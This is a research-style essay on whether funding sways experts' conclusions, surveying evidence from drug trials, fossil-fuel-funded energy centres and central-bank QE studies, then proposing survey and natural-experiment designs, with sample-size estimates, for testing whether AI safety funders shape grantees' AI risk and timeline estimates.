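Clinical trials are easier to compare than opinions, because most declare their funding and many measure similar outcomes. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* counts hundreds of studies of industry influence published since the mid-1990s. Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 such papers, covering more than 8,000 trials, in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an international network that summarises medical evidence.

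Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if 60% of other studies found that a drug worked, about 76% of sponsored studies would. The evidence on side effects was too limited to show a difference.

Sloppy methods don't seem to be the reason. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how well the studies randomised patients or followed them up, and the sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. They conclude that the standard checks miss an industry bias. A company could, for instance, run a careful trial against a weak competitor. But companies may also fund mainly drugs that already look promising, in which case their trials would succeed more often even if everyone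 involved were neutral.

The review also found that conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies. This is harder to explain by the choice of promising drugs, because a promising drug should improve the results and the conclusions together. Sponsorship seems to have affected how researchers interpreted their data. However, the finding comes from only six papers, and its 95 percent confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.98 almost includes 1, or no difference.

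Animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, show a similar split. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that 18 of 19 industry-funded studies reached conclusions favouring the statin, compared with 21 of 28 studies without industry funding. Yet the studies without industry funding found larger benefits. The difference in conclusions could be due to chance, but if it is real, industry-funded researchers judged statins more favourably despite finding smaller benefits.

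*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 highly cited trials with at least some industry money. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone (92 percent) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80 percent). Since all of these trials had some industry money, the comparison can't show how trials without any would have turned out. Doctors also probably cite successful trials more than failed ones, so a list of highly cited trials leaves out many of the failures needed for a fair count.

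### University energy centres

Energy policy is closer to AI safety because its experts write reports and recommendations instead of running trials, but there is much less research on whether funding influences them. Northeastern University's *University funding from fossil fuels slowing switch to green energy* describes a review in which six researchers went through thousands of articles on industry funding of research and found only a handful about oil and gas companies.

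The best-known study is Almond, Du and Papp's *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (2022). They collected reports from 26 centres in the United States, Britain and Canada and scored the tone of 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources, using VADER, a program with a list of positive and negative word values. Centres with heavy fossil-fuel funding wrote more positively when they mentioned natural gas than when they mentioned renewables, and were as positive about gas as the American Gas Association, a trade group. At centres that depended less on such money, solar and hydropower scored higher than gas.

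Almond, Du and Papp had difficulty coding the funding. They relied on donors that centres named publicly, but many centres named none, and few gave the size or date of a donation. Only 23 percent of the reports from MIT, Columbia and Stanford between 2009 and 2020 acknowledged their funders. Without dates, nobody can check whether a centre became more favourable to gas after it received the money.

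Jason Bordoff of Columbia's energy centre, one of the centres in the study, and the Columbia economist Geoffrey Heal criticised the scoring in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025). They pointed out that VADER rates the mood of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas. When they tested the sentence "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas," VADER gave it a strongly positive score of 0.735 on a scale from −1 to 1. It also gave a positive score to a staff member's job title, Director of Global Natural Gas Markets. About a third of the 1,556 extracts from the centre's reports were bits of tables, page headers and other non-sentences, and VADER scored nearly 80 percent of these as positive.

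Bordoff and Heal then had ChatGPT judge the attitude to natural gas in the same 1,556 extracts:

| Attitude to natural gas | VADER | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68% | 24% |
| Neutral | 16% | 65% |
| Negative | 16% | 11% |

This is a serious problem for the claim that the Columbia centre writes positively about gas, although ChatGPT still found more than twice as many positive extracts as negative ones. It is less of a problem for the claim that centres differ, because if VADER made the same mistakes everywhere, every centre's score would be wrong by a similar amount and the differences between them could remain. Testing this would require rescoring the reports of all 26 centres, and Bordoff and Heal rescored only one centre's.

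VADER's mistakes may differ between centres, however, because the centres write about different subjects. Columbia's centre covers markets and geopolitics, while many of the comparison centres focus on sustainability. A report on Russian pipelines contains words such as "security" and "growth" that a report on methane leaks might not. Bordoff and Heal think this difference in subject could explain the entire result. But donors may prefer centres that study gas markets, in which case the difference in subject would result from funders' choice of centres.

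Almond, Du and Papp found that the fossil-funded centres wrote more positively when they named companies that funded them. Pressure from donors could explain this, but a sentence thanking a donor would also score as positive. Bordoff and Heal reply that the fossil-funded centres showed no favourable sentiment towards oil, even though most of the donors earn far more from oil than from gas. Their point is somewhat persuasive, but the companies may have cared more about what experts said on gas, since its role in the move away from fossil fuels was still in dispute.

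Both sides work at Columbia, and Bordoff and Heal were partly defending an institution that takes the money. They say in *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* that the centre receives mostly general gifts, which it can spend as it chooses. Such gifts limit a donor's control over any particular report, but they don't remove a centre's incentive to keep the donor. Bordoff and Heal also note that Almond, Du and Papp acknowledge having no causal evidence.

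### Central bankers who judge their own policy

After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought bonds on a huge scale to revive their economies, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). Economists disagree about how well it worked, and many of those who have measured its effects work for the banks that carried it out. In *Fifty shades of QE* (2021), Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues collected 54 studies of QE in the United States, Britain and the euro area. Two teams of two economists separately recorded each study's main estimates and then settled their differences. Fabo and colleagues classified the studies' 116 authors by their main employer when each study first came out.

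The papers with at least one central-bank author found larger effects at the peak:

| Peak effect of QE | Central-bank papers, mean | Academic papers, mean | Central-bank papers, median | Academic papers, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output | 1.75% | 1.00% | 1.53% | 1.00% |
| Price level | 1.79% | 0.54% | 1.17% | 0.40% |

Every central-bank paper that assessed the statistical significance of the effect on output called it significant, while only half of the academic papers did. Central bankers also described their findings in more positive language, as measured by a list of adjectives that Fabo and colleagues drew up for economics papers. Two existing word lists, one for general use and one for companies' financial reports, showed no significant difference, so this result, like the one on natural gas, depends on which word list is used.

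Fabo and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for the gap. It was similar when they looked only at published papers or gave more weight to papers with many citations, so it probably doesn't reflect a difference in quality. It also remained when they compared papers that used the same type of economic model. They left model type out of their main analysis because an author who wanted a large effect could choose a model likely to produce one, so controlling for that choice might hide some of the influence they were looking for.

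In their most original test, they checked whether central banks reward large estimates. They ranked job titles from one to six and followed 27 researchers, who had written 23 of the papers, to their next change of position. Researchers whose estimates of the peak effect on output were one standard deviation higher rose about 0.6 of a rank more, or a little over half the distance from economist to senior economist. But the test used only 33 author-paper pairs. Estimates of the effect on inflation had no such link to promotion, and the link for output was no longer significant when the sample included researchers with no recorded career change. Even a reliable link would show only that an incentive existed, not that researchers noticed it or adjusted their results.

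Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, provides another test of influence because its leaders publicly opposed QE. If researchers follow their bosses, its staff should report smaller effects. On average, their estimates of the peak effect on output were 0.88 percentage points below those of academics, while estimates from the euro area's other central banks were 0.44 points above. This comparison is useful because a general tendency of central bankers to believe in their tools wouldn't produce lower estimates at the Bundesbank. But only two of the Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output, and economists who distrust QE may prefer to work there, so the test can't rule out self-selection. For inflation, the Bundesbank's estimates were higher than the academics'. Fabo and colleagues attribute this to the traditional German fear that printing money raises prices, which is plausible but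 makes the theory that researchers follow their bosses harder to disprove.

Fabo and colleagues also surveyed the heads of research at 54 central banks, of whom 24 replied. Managers reviewed every draft before publication at nine of the banks and assigned topics at least sometimes at 17. These managers could have influenced results, though many may simply have improved the papers. Fabo and colleagues say they have no evidence on whether people who already believe in QE choose to work at central banks. Such self-selection is the main rival explanation, and it also complicates any comparison of AI safety grantees with other researchers.

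### The argument about outliers

In *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* (2023), Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek questioned the size of the gap by rerunning the analysis with methods that give less weight to extreme values. Both had worked at the Bank of England and have papers among the 54. In the original analysis, QE purchases worth 1 percent of the economy raised output by 0.16 percentage points more in central-bank papers than in academic ones. The difference fell to 0.06 points when they compared medians, and to 0.02 with a method that discounts outliers more heavily. Neither figure was statistically significant. The results on tone and careers held up.

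Fabo and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Fifty Shades of QE: Robust Evidence* (2023). They argued that the outliers are not errors. The five papers with the largest peak effects on output all appeared in respectable journals, and central bankers have cited several of the high estimates in speeches. They also compared the two groups at 152 points across the range of estimates. The central bankers' estimates were higher at 151 of them, but most of the differences were not significant.

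In their reply, they report that none of the ten papers with the largest peak effects on output came from academics alone. Judging by the averages in their original study, about three-quarters of the output estimates came from papers with a central-bank author, so this would happen by chance about one time in 20. None of the top 17 papers for inflation came from academics alone either, which is much less likely to be chance.

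Both sides may be right, because the typical central banker could be only slightly more optimistic than the typical academic even if nearly all the very optimistic papers come from central banks. The median is the better guide to whether ordinary researchers shade their findings, and the evidence from it is weak. But if the concern is which findings reach the public, a few famous papers can matter more than all the others. A comparison of grantees' risk estimates could easily run into the same dispute, since a few people give very high estimates.

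### The price of a change of topic

Money can also influence what experts study without changing what they find. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) examined how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular topics. He found that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change what they work on even slightly.

If this holds elsewhere, a funder with strong interests will mostly pay people who were already working on nearby topics, so funder selection would matter more than conversion. But changing topic means learning new methods and giving up a lead over competitors, while changing an answer from 10 to 15 percent requires neither. AI safety funders also support many students and career changers, who have put less work into their old subject. Myers's result is therefore a poor guide to how easily a grant could shift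 a stated estimate.

### Profits and checkable results

Drug companies and oil companies make money when experts reach certain conclusions. A philanthropist earns nothing when a grantee puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent instead of 2. She may still like to hear that her cause is important, and her advisers' careers depend on it being seen that way, but these motives are weaker and harder to measure than profit. The central banks are the closest parallel because they don't sell QE but do have a reputation to protect. The gap in the QE studies suggests that experts' findings can line up with a payer's views even when the payer has no profit motive. But central banks employ their researchers and vet their papers, which gives them more control than a grant usually gives a funder.

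The other obstacle is that an estimate of extinction risk has no results section to compare it with. Another team can repeat a drug trial, and reviewers can compare the trial's conclusions with its data, which is how Lundh and colleagues found their best evidence of slanted interpretation. Research on QE is somewhere in between, since nobody can observe the same economy without QE, and Fabo and colleagues admit they can't say whether the central bankers or the academics are closer to the truth.

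The lack of a check makes it easier for grantees to slant their answers, but it also leaves more room for honest disagreement. Two honest teams with the same trial data should mostly reach the same conclusion, so a gap between them is suspicious in itself. But people can read the same arguments about AI and honestly arrive at estimates as far apart as 1 percent and 30 percent.

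## Study designs that could separate the effect of money

A single survey can show that grantees and other researchers give different estimates, but not whether money caused the difference. Testing that requires a situation in which people's funding, or the audience for their answers, changes while everything else stays much the same. Seven study designs come close to this. No published study appears to have applied any of them to AI safety grantees, though some of the data already exist.

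### Applicants near the funding line

Suppose a funder scores proposals out of 100 and funds those that score 70 or more. An applicant who scored 71 and one who scored 69 both wanted to work on AI safety, and the funder rated them almost equally. If applicants who scored 71 later give higher risk estimates than those who scored 69, self-selection and funder selection are unlikely to be the reason.

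If a funder supports only proposals that score above a cutoff, such as 70 points, an analyst can estimate the effect of funding with a method called regression discontinuity. She needs the funder's scores and a survey of applicants on both sides of the cutoff, taken a year or two after the decision. Risk estimates may rise gradually with the score, for example because graders like proposals from worried people, so she fits one trend to the applicants below the cutoff and another to those above it. The jump between the trends at the cutoff is the funding effect for borderline applicants.

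Some rejected applicants will find money elsewhere, which makes the jump smaller. The analyst can correct for this:

*funding effect = jump in the average estimate / jump in the share of people with funding*

If 95 percent of people just above the line and 35 percent of those just below it get network money, the share with network money jumps by 0.60 at the line. A three-point jump in the average risk estimate then implies a funding effect of five points, which is three divided by 0.60.

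The design fails if graders raise their favourites' scores above the cutoff, or if the funder never gave scores. Rejected applicants who plan to reapply may also feel as much pressure as grantees. The biggest problem is the small number of people. *Long-Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) reports 34 grantees and an acceptance rate of 54 percent, which implies about 29 rejections among the applications that passed the first screening. Only a few of those 63 people can have been close to the cutoff. *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) describes a round of AI safety fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in which an outside panel of 25 academics chose nine of almost 100 applicants. An outside panel makes it less likely that the funder's own opinions decide who wins, but nine winners are far too few for this design.

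A lottery would isolate the effect of money more cleanly. The funder could fund the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots for those in between, so that only chance decided who in the middle group got money. The FTX Future Fund did something similar in 2022, when it partly randomised which of its outside advisers got their own budgets and which could only recommend grants.

### The same people before and after a grant

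An analyst could survey applicants before the funder decides and again a year later. Let F be the average estimate of those who get a grant and R the average of those who don't, with 1 for the first survey and 2 for the second. Then

*funding effect = (F₂ − F₁) − (R₂ − R₁)*

Adjusting for the change among rejected applicants removes the effect of anything that would have happened without the grant, such as a reaction to a new AI model. Suppose both groups start with a typical risk estimate of 10 percent, and a year later the grantees give 20 percent and the rejected applicants give 15 percent. The grantees' odds have risen from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, while the rejected applicants' odds have risen by a factor of 1.59. The grant therefore multiplied the odds by 2.25 / 1.59, or about 1.4.

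This calculation assumes that the two groups' estimates would have changed equally if nobody had received a grant. That could be wrong if, for example, funders favoured newcomers to the subject, whose estimates might have kept rising anyway. Surveying everyone twice before the funding decision would let the analyst check whether the groups' estimates were already diverging.

Applicants may shade their answers to suit the funder while they wait for a decision. If rejected applicants go back to giving their honest views, the formula still captures the effect of this pressure, because funded applicants keep shading their answers and rejected ones stop. If rejected applicants plan to reapply, they have reason to keep shading theirs, and the effect cancels out. An outside team should therefore run the first survey, ideally before people apply. The second survey should ask about plans to apply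 for funding, and it must include people who have left the field.

### When funding stops for an unrelated reason

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund is the nearest thing the field has had to a natural experiment, because the exchange that financed it failed for reasons unrelated to what the grantees thought about AI. The fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. By the middle of that year it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, 76 of them in AI. Its team resigned on 10 November. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

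An analyst could compare grantees who never got their money with those who had already received all of it. If pressure had raised the grantees' stated estimates, the unpaid grantees should have moved back towards the estimates they would have given without that pressure. If the arguments had persuaded them, most should have kept their views. ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after the resignations and probably changed many people's estimates, but it reached both groups.

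Replacement funding complicates this comparison. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for new money, but warned that its standards were rising and that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them. Those who stayed funded had therefore been selected by a second funder, and they had a new reason to please a funder with similar concerns. Grantees who had already received their money were affected too, because some worried about having to return it to the exchange's creditors. The analyst could keep people in their original groups whatever happened to them later, which would avoid the second round of selection but make any effect harder to detect.

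Some estimates from before the collapse exist. The 2022 ESPAI took place that summer, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June through October 2022 (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). But few of the tournament's 169 participants are likely to have had an AI grant from the Future Fund, and AI Impacts promised anonymity to the ESPAI's respondents. No one appears to have surveyed the affected grantees both before and after the collapse. A study would now have to rely on public statements with known dates, which would mostly come from unusually outspoken people.

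A funder's exit from an area is a weaker test because the funder chooses which areas to leave. *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 14 June 2024) announced that the foundation would drop a handful of sub-causes, which it said made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking. Good Ventures said it wanted to concentrate on strategies where its leaders felt "more bought in". An exit that depends on what the leaders believe could easily favour grantees who agree with them.

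The cuts also seem to have affected few AI safety researchers. In *Has your organisation lost funding*, a forum post, someone at the research group Rethink Priorities says it lost funding for work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and guesses that it also lost funding for research on digital sentience because of the change. Another funder, The Navigation Fund, promised to sustain the insect work through 2026. By October 2025, Good Ventures was again willing to fund work on digital minds.

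A windfall could test the effect of money as well as a collapse could, since it would let funders support people they would otherwise have rejected. Donations pledged by Anthropic's staff may be the next large windfall. However, the value of their shares depends partly on how fast AI progresses, and so do timeline estimates. A change in a donor's wealth that was unrelated to AI would be a better test.

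### Following the funder's published numbers

If grantees copy their funder, their estimates should change soon after the funder publishes a new estimate. If the grantees and the funder are reacting to the same news, their estimates should change at about the same time as other researchers' estimates. To tell which is happening, an analyst needs frequent, dated estimates from grantees and other researchers, along with the dates of the funder's revisions.

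People at the main funders have published enough estimates to make a start. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), the person who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022 gave both his old timelines and his new ones. These can be set beside other dated estimates:

| Date | Source of the estimate | Timeline estimate |
|---|---|---|
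| 2020 | Ajeya Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy | 50% by about 2050 |
| November 2021 | The head of its AI risk work | At least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 |
| 2022 | Cotra's update | 50% by about 2040 |
| September 2022 | Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund | 20% by 2043, 60% by 2100 |
| March 2023 | Open Philanthropy's contest judges | About 10% to 45% by 2043 |
| 2025 | The former head of its AI risk work | Over 50% by about 2031 |

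Because the estimates use different definitions of AI, the analyst should compare how each person's estimate changes over time rather than compare estimates between people, and should subtract the change among AI researchers in general over the same period. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, those researchers' median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, so a similar change among grantees in those months wouldn't be evidence of copying. A revision would be most informative if it ran opposite to what recent news would suggest, for instance if a funder published a later date for AGI just as benchmark scores were rising quickly.

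Publication dates can be a very poor guide to when a funder's staff formed a view, because staff discuss their views long before they publish them. A contributor to one Open Philanthropy report on how fast AI could take off recalled in the same discussion that its basic model existed by December 2021, but the report came out about two months after ChatGPT's release. Grantees who had heard the argument from staff in 2022 would have seemed to reach the conclusion before their funder. Another commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential.

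Researchers who follow a funder's report may be persuaded by its argument rather than responding to pressure. If so, unfunded readers should follow it too. Persuasion can also lead people away from the funder's number. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, replacing the inputs he disagreed with and arriving at a median of around 2030, some 20 years earlier than hers. He said working with the model had changed his intuitions, so Cotra's report influenced him a great deal without bringing him closer to her date.

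### Named and anonymous answers

Pressure affects what people are willing to say, so its effect should depend on who will hear them. An analyst could tell a random half of respondents that she will publish their answers under their names, and promise the other half anonymity. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold the same views on average. A difference between their answers would therefore come from whether they expected to be named.

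Unfunded researchers also care how they look. A professor might lower her estimate when her name is on it so that colleagues won't think her eccentric. The comparison therefore has to include both groups:

*extra effect of naming on grantees = (named − anonymous, grantees) − (named − anonymous, others)*

Suppose grantees typically answer 20 percent under their names and 15 percent anonymously, while unfunded researchers answer 8 and 10 percent. Answering under their names multiplies the grantees' odds by 1.42 and the unfunded researchers' odds by 0.78. It therefore raises grantees' odds by a factor of 1.8 relative to those of unfunded researchers.

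Grantees might give higher estimates to impress their colleagues, not their funder. The analyst could test this with a third version in which only the funder sees the names. If grantees give higher estimates to the funder than they give anonymously, their colleagues' opinions can't be the reason.

People who dislike the named version may refuse to take part, especially sceptical grantees, who have the most to lose. The analyst should therefore get everyone's consent to all the versions before assigning anyone to one, and must convince grantees that anonymity is real. People can also come to sincerely believe a view that suits their career. They would give the same answer in private as in public, so the experiment could find no difference even if money had changed their beliefs.

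### Forecasts that have resolved

Timeline estimates imply predictions about the near future, and researchers can compare those predictions with what happened. A biased group should make errors that mostly point in one direction. A well-informed group should make small errors. The two are connected by a standard formula:

*average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors*

The first term on the right measures how far forecasts lean one way, and the second measures how much they scatter around that lean.

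Epoch AI reviewed a 2025 forecasting survey by the website AI Digest, with 421 participants who had mostly come through its newsletter and posts on X. They resembled many people in AI safety. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10 percent chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. These were some of their forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
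|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16B | $30.4B | −$14.4B |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | +1.4 points |

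The average error on the four benchmarks was −6.6 points, so people with short timelines slightly underestimated progress. The square of that average is 43, while the average squared error was 152, so most of the error came from scatter. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, because it combined early answers that were about 30 percent too low with answers given after OpenAI announced its o3 model that were about 10 percent too high.

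The forecasters didn't consistently exaggerate danger either. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' danger from medium to high for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and it did. They gave 60 and 65 percent chances that the ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own would rise, and both rose.

Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the AI research benchmarks (higher is better), and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Short timelines were therefore not a sign of bias or better knowledge over a single year, at least among people who chose to enter.

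None of these results compares funded with unfunded forecasters. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. SFF helps to fund the project, so these rankings count against the idea that grantees are poor judges of AI. But the three are only the staff who agreed to publish their names. The project also helped write Epoch's review, and one of its employees chose the scoring method. Where the three did worst, they had expected faster progress than occurred.

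The 2022 tournament compared experts with outsiders. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across four measures of AI progress, experts had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to the outcomes that occurred, while superforecasters had given them 9.7 percent. Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts were closer. This fits the explanation that people who work on AI know more about it, and it's hard to reconcile with a strong bias towards predicting fast progress.

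However, the experts may have done better on AI because they generally expected more change, rather than because they knew more. They also expected more progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were less accurate. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

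Yudkowsky suggested that superforecasters might have sensed which kind of disagreement Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. But according to Schukraft, Open Philanthropy didn't fund the tournament, and its grants to the institute came two months after the tournament ended. One commenter pointed out that the superforecasters expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy did, and would have moved closer to its view if they had wanted to please it.

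Forecasts from groups that had less to do with AI safety funding were mediocre too. Rethink Priorities scored the predictions in the 2016 ESPAI and got a Brier score of about 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, so answering 50 percent every time would give 0.25. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from the prediction website Metaculus in 2019. On the 69 questions that had resolved, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of publications. If the funder's involvement had led them to exaggerate, their errors should have been in the same direction.

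Scoring forecasts against outcomes can't test estimates of extinction risk, and accuracy on near-term questions does little to show which of those estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

### Distance from the funder's view

A study that looks only at averages could miss pressure entirely. Someone who wants to please a funder will move towards the funder's number, which means going up if she starts below it and down if she starts above it. Suppose the strength of the pull is w, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. In log-odds,

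*stated estimate = held estimate + w × (funder's estimate − held estimate)*

Suppose a funder's estimate is 20 percent, and half of its grantees privately believe 9 percent while the other half believe 39 percent. If w is 0.5, they say 14 and 29 percent, which halves each grantee's distance from the funder in log-odds. The spread within the group also halves, but the average log-odds is unchanged, so a test of averages would find no funding effect.

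The analyst should measure the average distance between each grantee's estimate and the funder's, and the standard deviation of the grantees' estimates. If funding pulls estimates toward the funder's, both should fall after people get a grant, and by more than they do among rejected applicants. This comparison matters because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, regardless of who pays them.

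Estimates may also cluster because colleagues influence each other or because a funder chooses people who already agree with it. Clustering would be better evidence of funding's influence if it appeared only after the grant, and only in answers given under the researchers' names.

The funder's estimate may also be hard to pin down. The estimates of existential catastrophe risk, given AGI by 2070, from the judges of Open Philanthropy's essay contest ranged from about 5 to about 50 percent (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants wouldn't tailor their work to one person's beliefs. The pressure on grantees depends on what they think the funder believes, so the survey should ask them to guess the funder's estimate and then measure how far their own estimates are from that guess.

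Accounts differ on how much grantees knew about Open Philanthropy's views. A former CHAI researcher recalled asking a staff member there for their opinion on a question and being refused, to avoid grantees "overfitting to their beliefs". Yudkowsky said that staff told MIRI which reports represented the view that would decide its chances of funding. One of those reports put the risk of AI catastrophe at around 5 percent. If he is right, the prospect of funding had little influence on MIRI's estimates, because the MIRI staff who answered the 2021 survey gave estimates of at least 66 percent on its second question.

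Funders have also offered money for analysis that changes their own estimates. In September 2022, Beckstead of the Future Fund gave a 15 percent chance that humanity would catastrophically lose control of AGI, assuming AGI arrived by 2070. He offered $500,000 for analysis that moved his estimate to 7 or 35 percent, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3 or above 75. He acknowledged that the prizes might encourage people to hold views different from his. The fund collapsed before it could pay.

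Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in its place, and most of the six winning essays argued for lower risk or later AI. Yudkowsky argued that this was predictable, because the organisation was comfortable with disagreement only in that direction. If so, the incentive would encourage people to give estimates below the funder's instead of closer to it. Nobody can tell whether the judges favoured one side without knowing what the other 129 entries argued. Analysts should still report whether grantees' estimates are above or below the funder's, as well as the size of the difference.

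### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what to expect if a single explanation accounted for the whole gap and grantees were the more worried group with shorter timelines:

| Test | Self-selection | Funder selection | Persuasion | Pressure | Better knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the funding line | No jump | No jump | Jump if the grant brings new arguments | Jump | Jump that grows with experience |
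| Before and after a grant | Equal changes | Equal changes | Grantees rise if the arguments are new to them | Grantees move towards the funder | Grantees move as they see evidence |
| Unrelated loss of funding | No change | No change | Views mostly last | Stated views drift back | Views mostly last |
| Funder's revision | Move with the news | Move with the news | All readers follow | Mainly grantees follow | Grantees move before others |
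| Named or anonymous | No extra gap | No extra gap | No extra gap | Named answers nearer the funder's | No extra gap |
| Resolved forecasts | Errors may lean towards fast AI | Errors may lean towards the funder's view | Errors lean if the arguments are wrong | Errors lean towards the funder's view | Smaller errors |
| Distance from the funder | No special closeness | Close before the grant | Move to where the arguments lead | Move closer from both sides | Move to where the evidence leads |

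Several explanations can be true at once, so real results will seldom match one column. Comparing applicants near the funding line and surveying researchers before and after a grant can both rule out selection, but neither can distinguish pressure from learning. Only the naming experiment directly tests for pressure, and it would miss persuasion. Combining it with the before-and-after survey would cover both pressure and persuasion.

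### How many people the designs need

A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

*people per group ≈ 16 × variance / difference²*

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance.

Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in base-10 log-odds (natural log-odds divided by 2.3). Doubling the odds adds 0.30 on this scale, so detecting it would require 16 × 1 / 0.30², or about 178 people per group. A 50 percent increase in the odds would require about 520 per group, and a tripling about 70.

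The assumed standard deviation is realistic for general researchers. The middle half of the 2024 ESPAI answers ran from 1 to 25 percent, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 if the log-odds follow a bell curve. The Summit attendees agreed more closely, with half of them answering between 14 and 50 percent, which implies about 0.6. At that spread, roughly 60 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling.

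These figures assume that people's answers are independent. If the study includes four people from each organisation and the correlation between colleagues' answers is 0.3, it needs 1.9 times as many people, or about 340 per group instead of 178. If wrong funding labels halved the observed gap, the study would need four times the original 178, or 712 per group.

Recruiting that many researchers would be difficult. The 2020 and 2021 surveys of AI safety researchers got only 75 and 44 replies. The field has grown since then, and Coefficient Giving, SFF and Manifund made 549 listed grants for AI safety in 2025, so 178 willing grantees may well exist. Finding 178 safety researchers with no network money would be much harder. The Long-Term Future Fund's December 2021 round had 34 grantees, so reaching 178 would have taken more than five rounds of that size, even if every grantee had replied and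 been close to the funding cutoff.

The naming experiment needs the most people because it compares two differences. This doubles the variance, so each of its four groups would need about 356 people, or 1,424 in all. Surveying the same people twice requires fewer people because it removes the lasting differences between them. If the correlation between a person's first and second answers is 0.8, the variance of the change is 2 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.4, and about 71 people per group would be enough. If colleagues' answers change in similar ways, this could rise to 135. Either Coefficient Giving or Manifund could probably supply that many grantees within a year or two if it let an outside team survey all its applicants before choosing among them.
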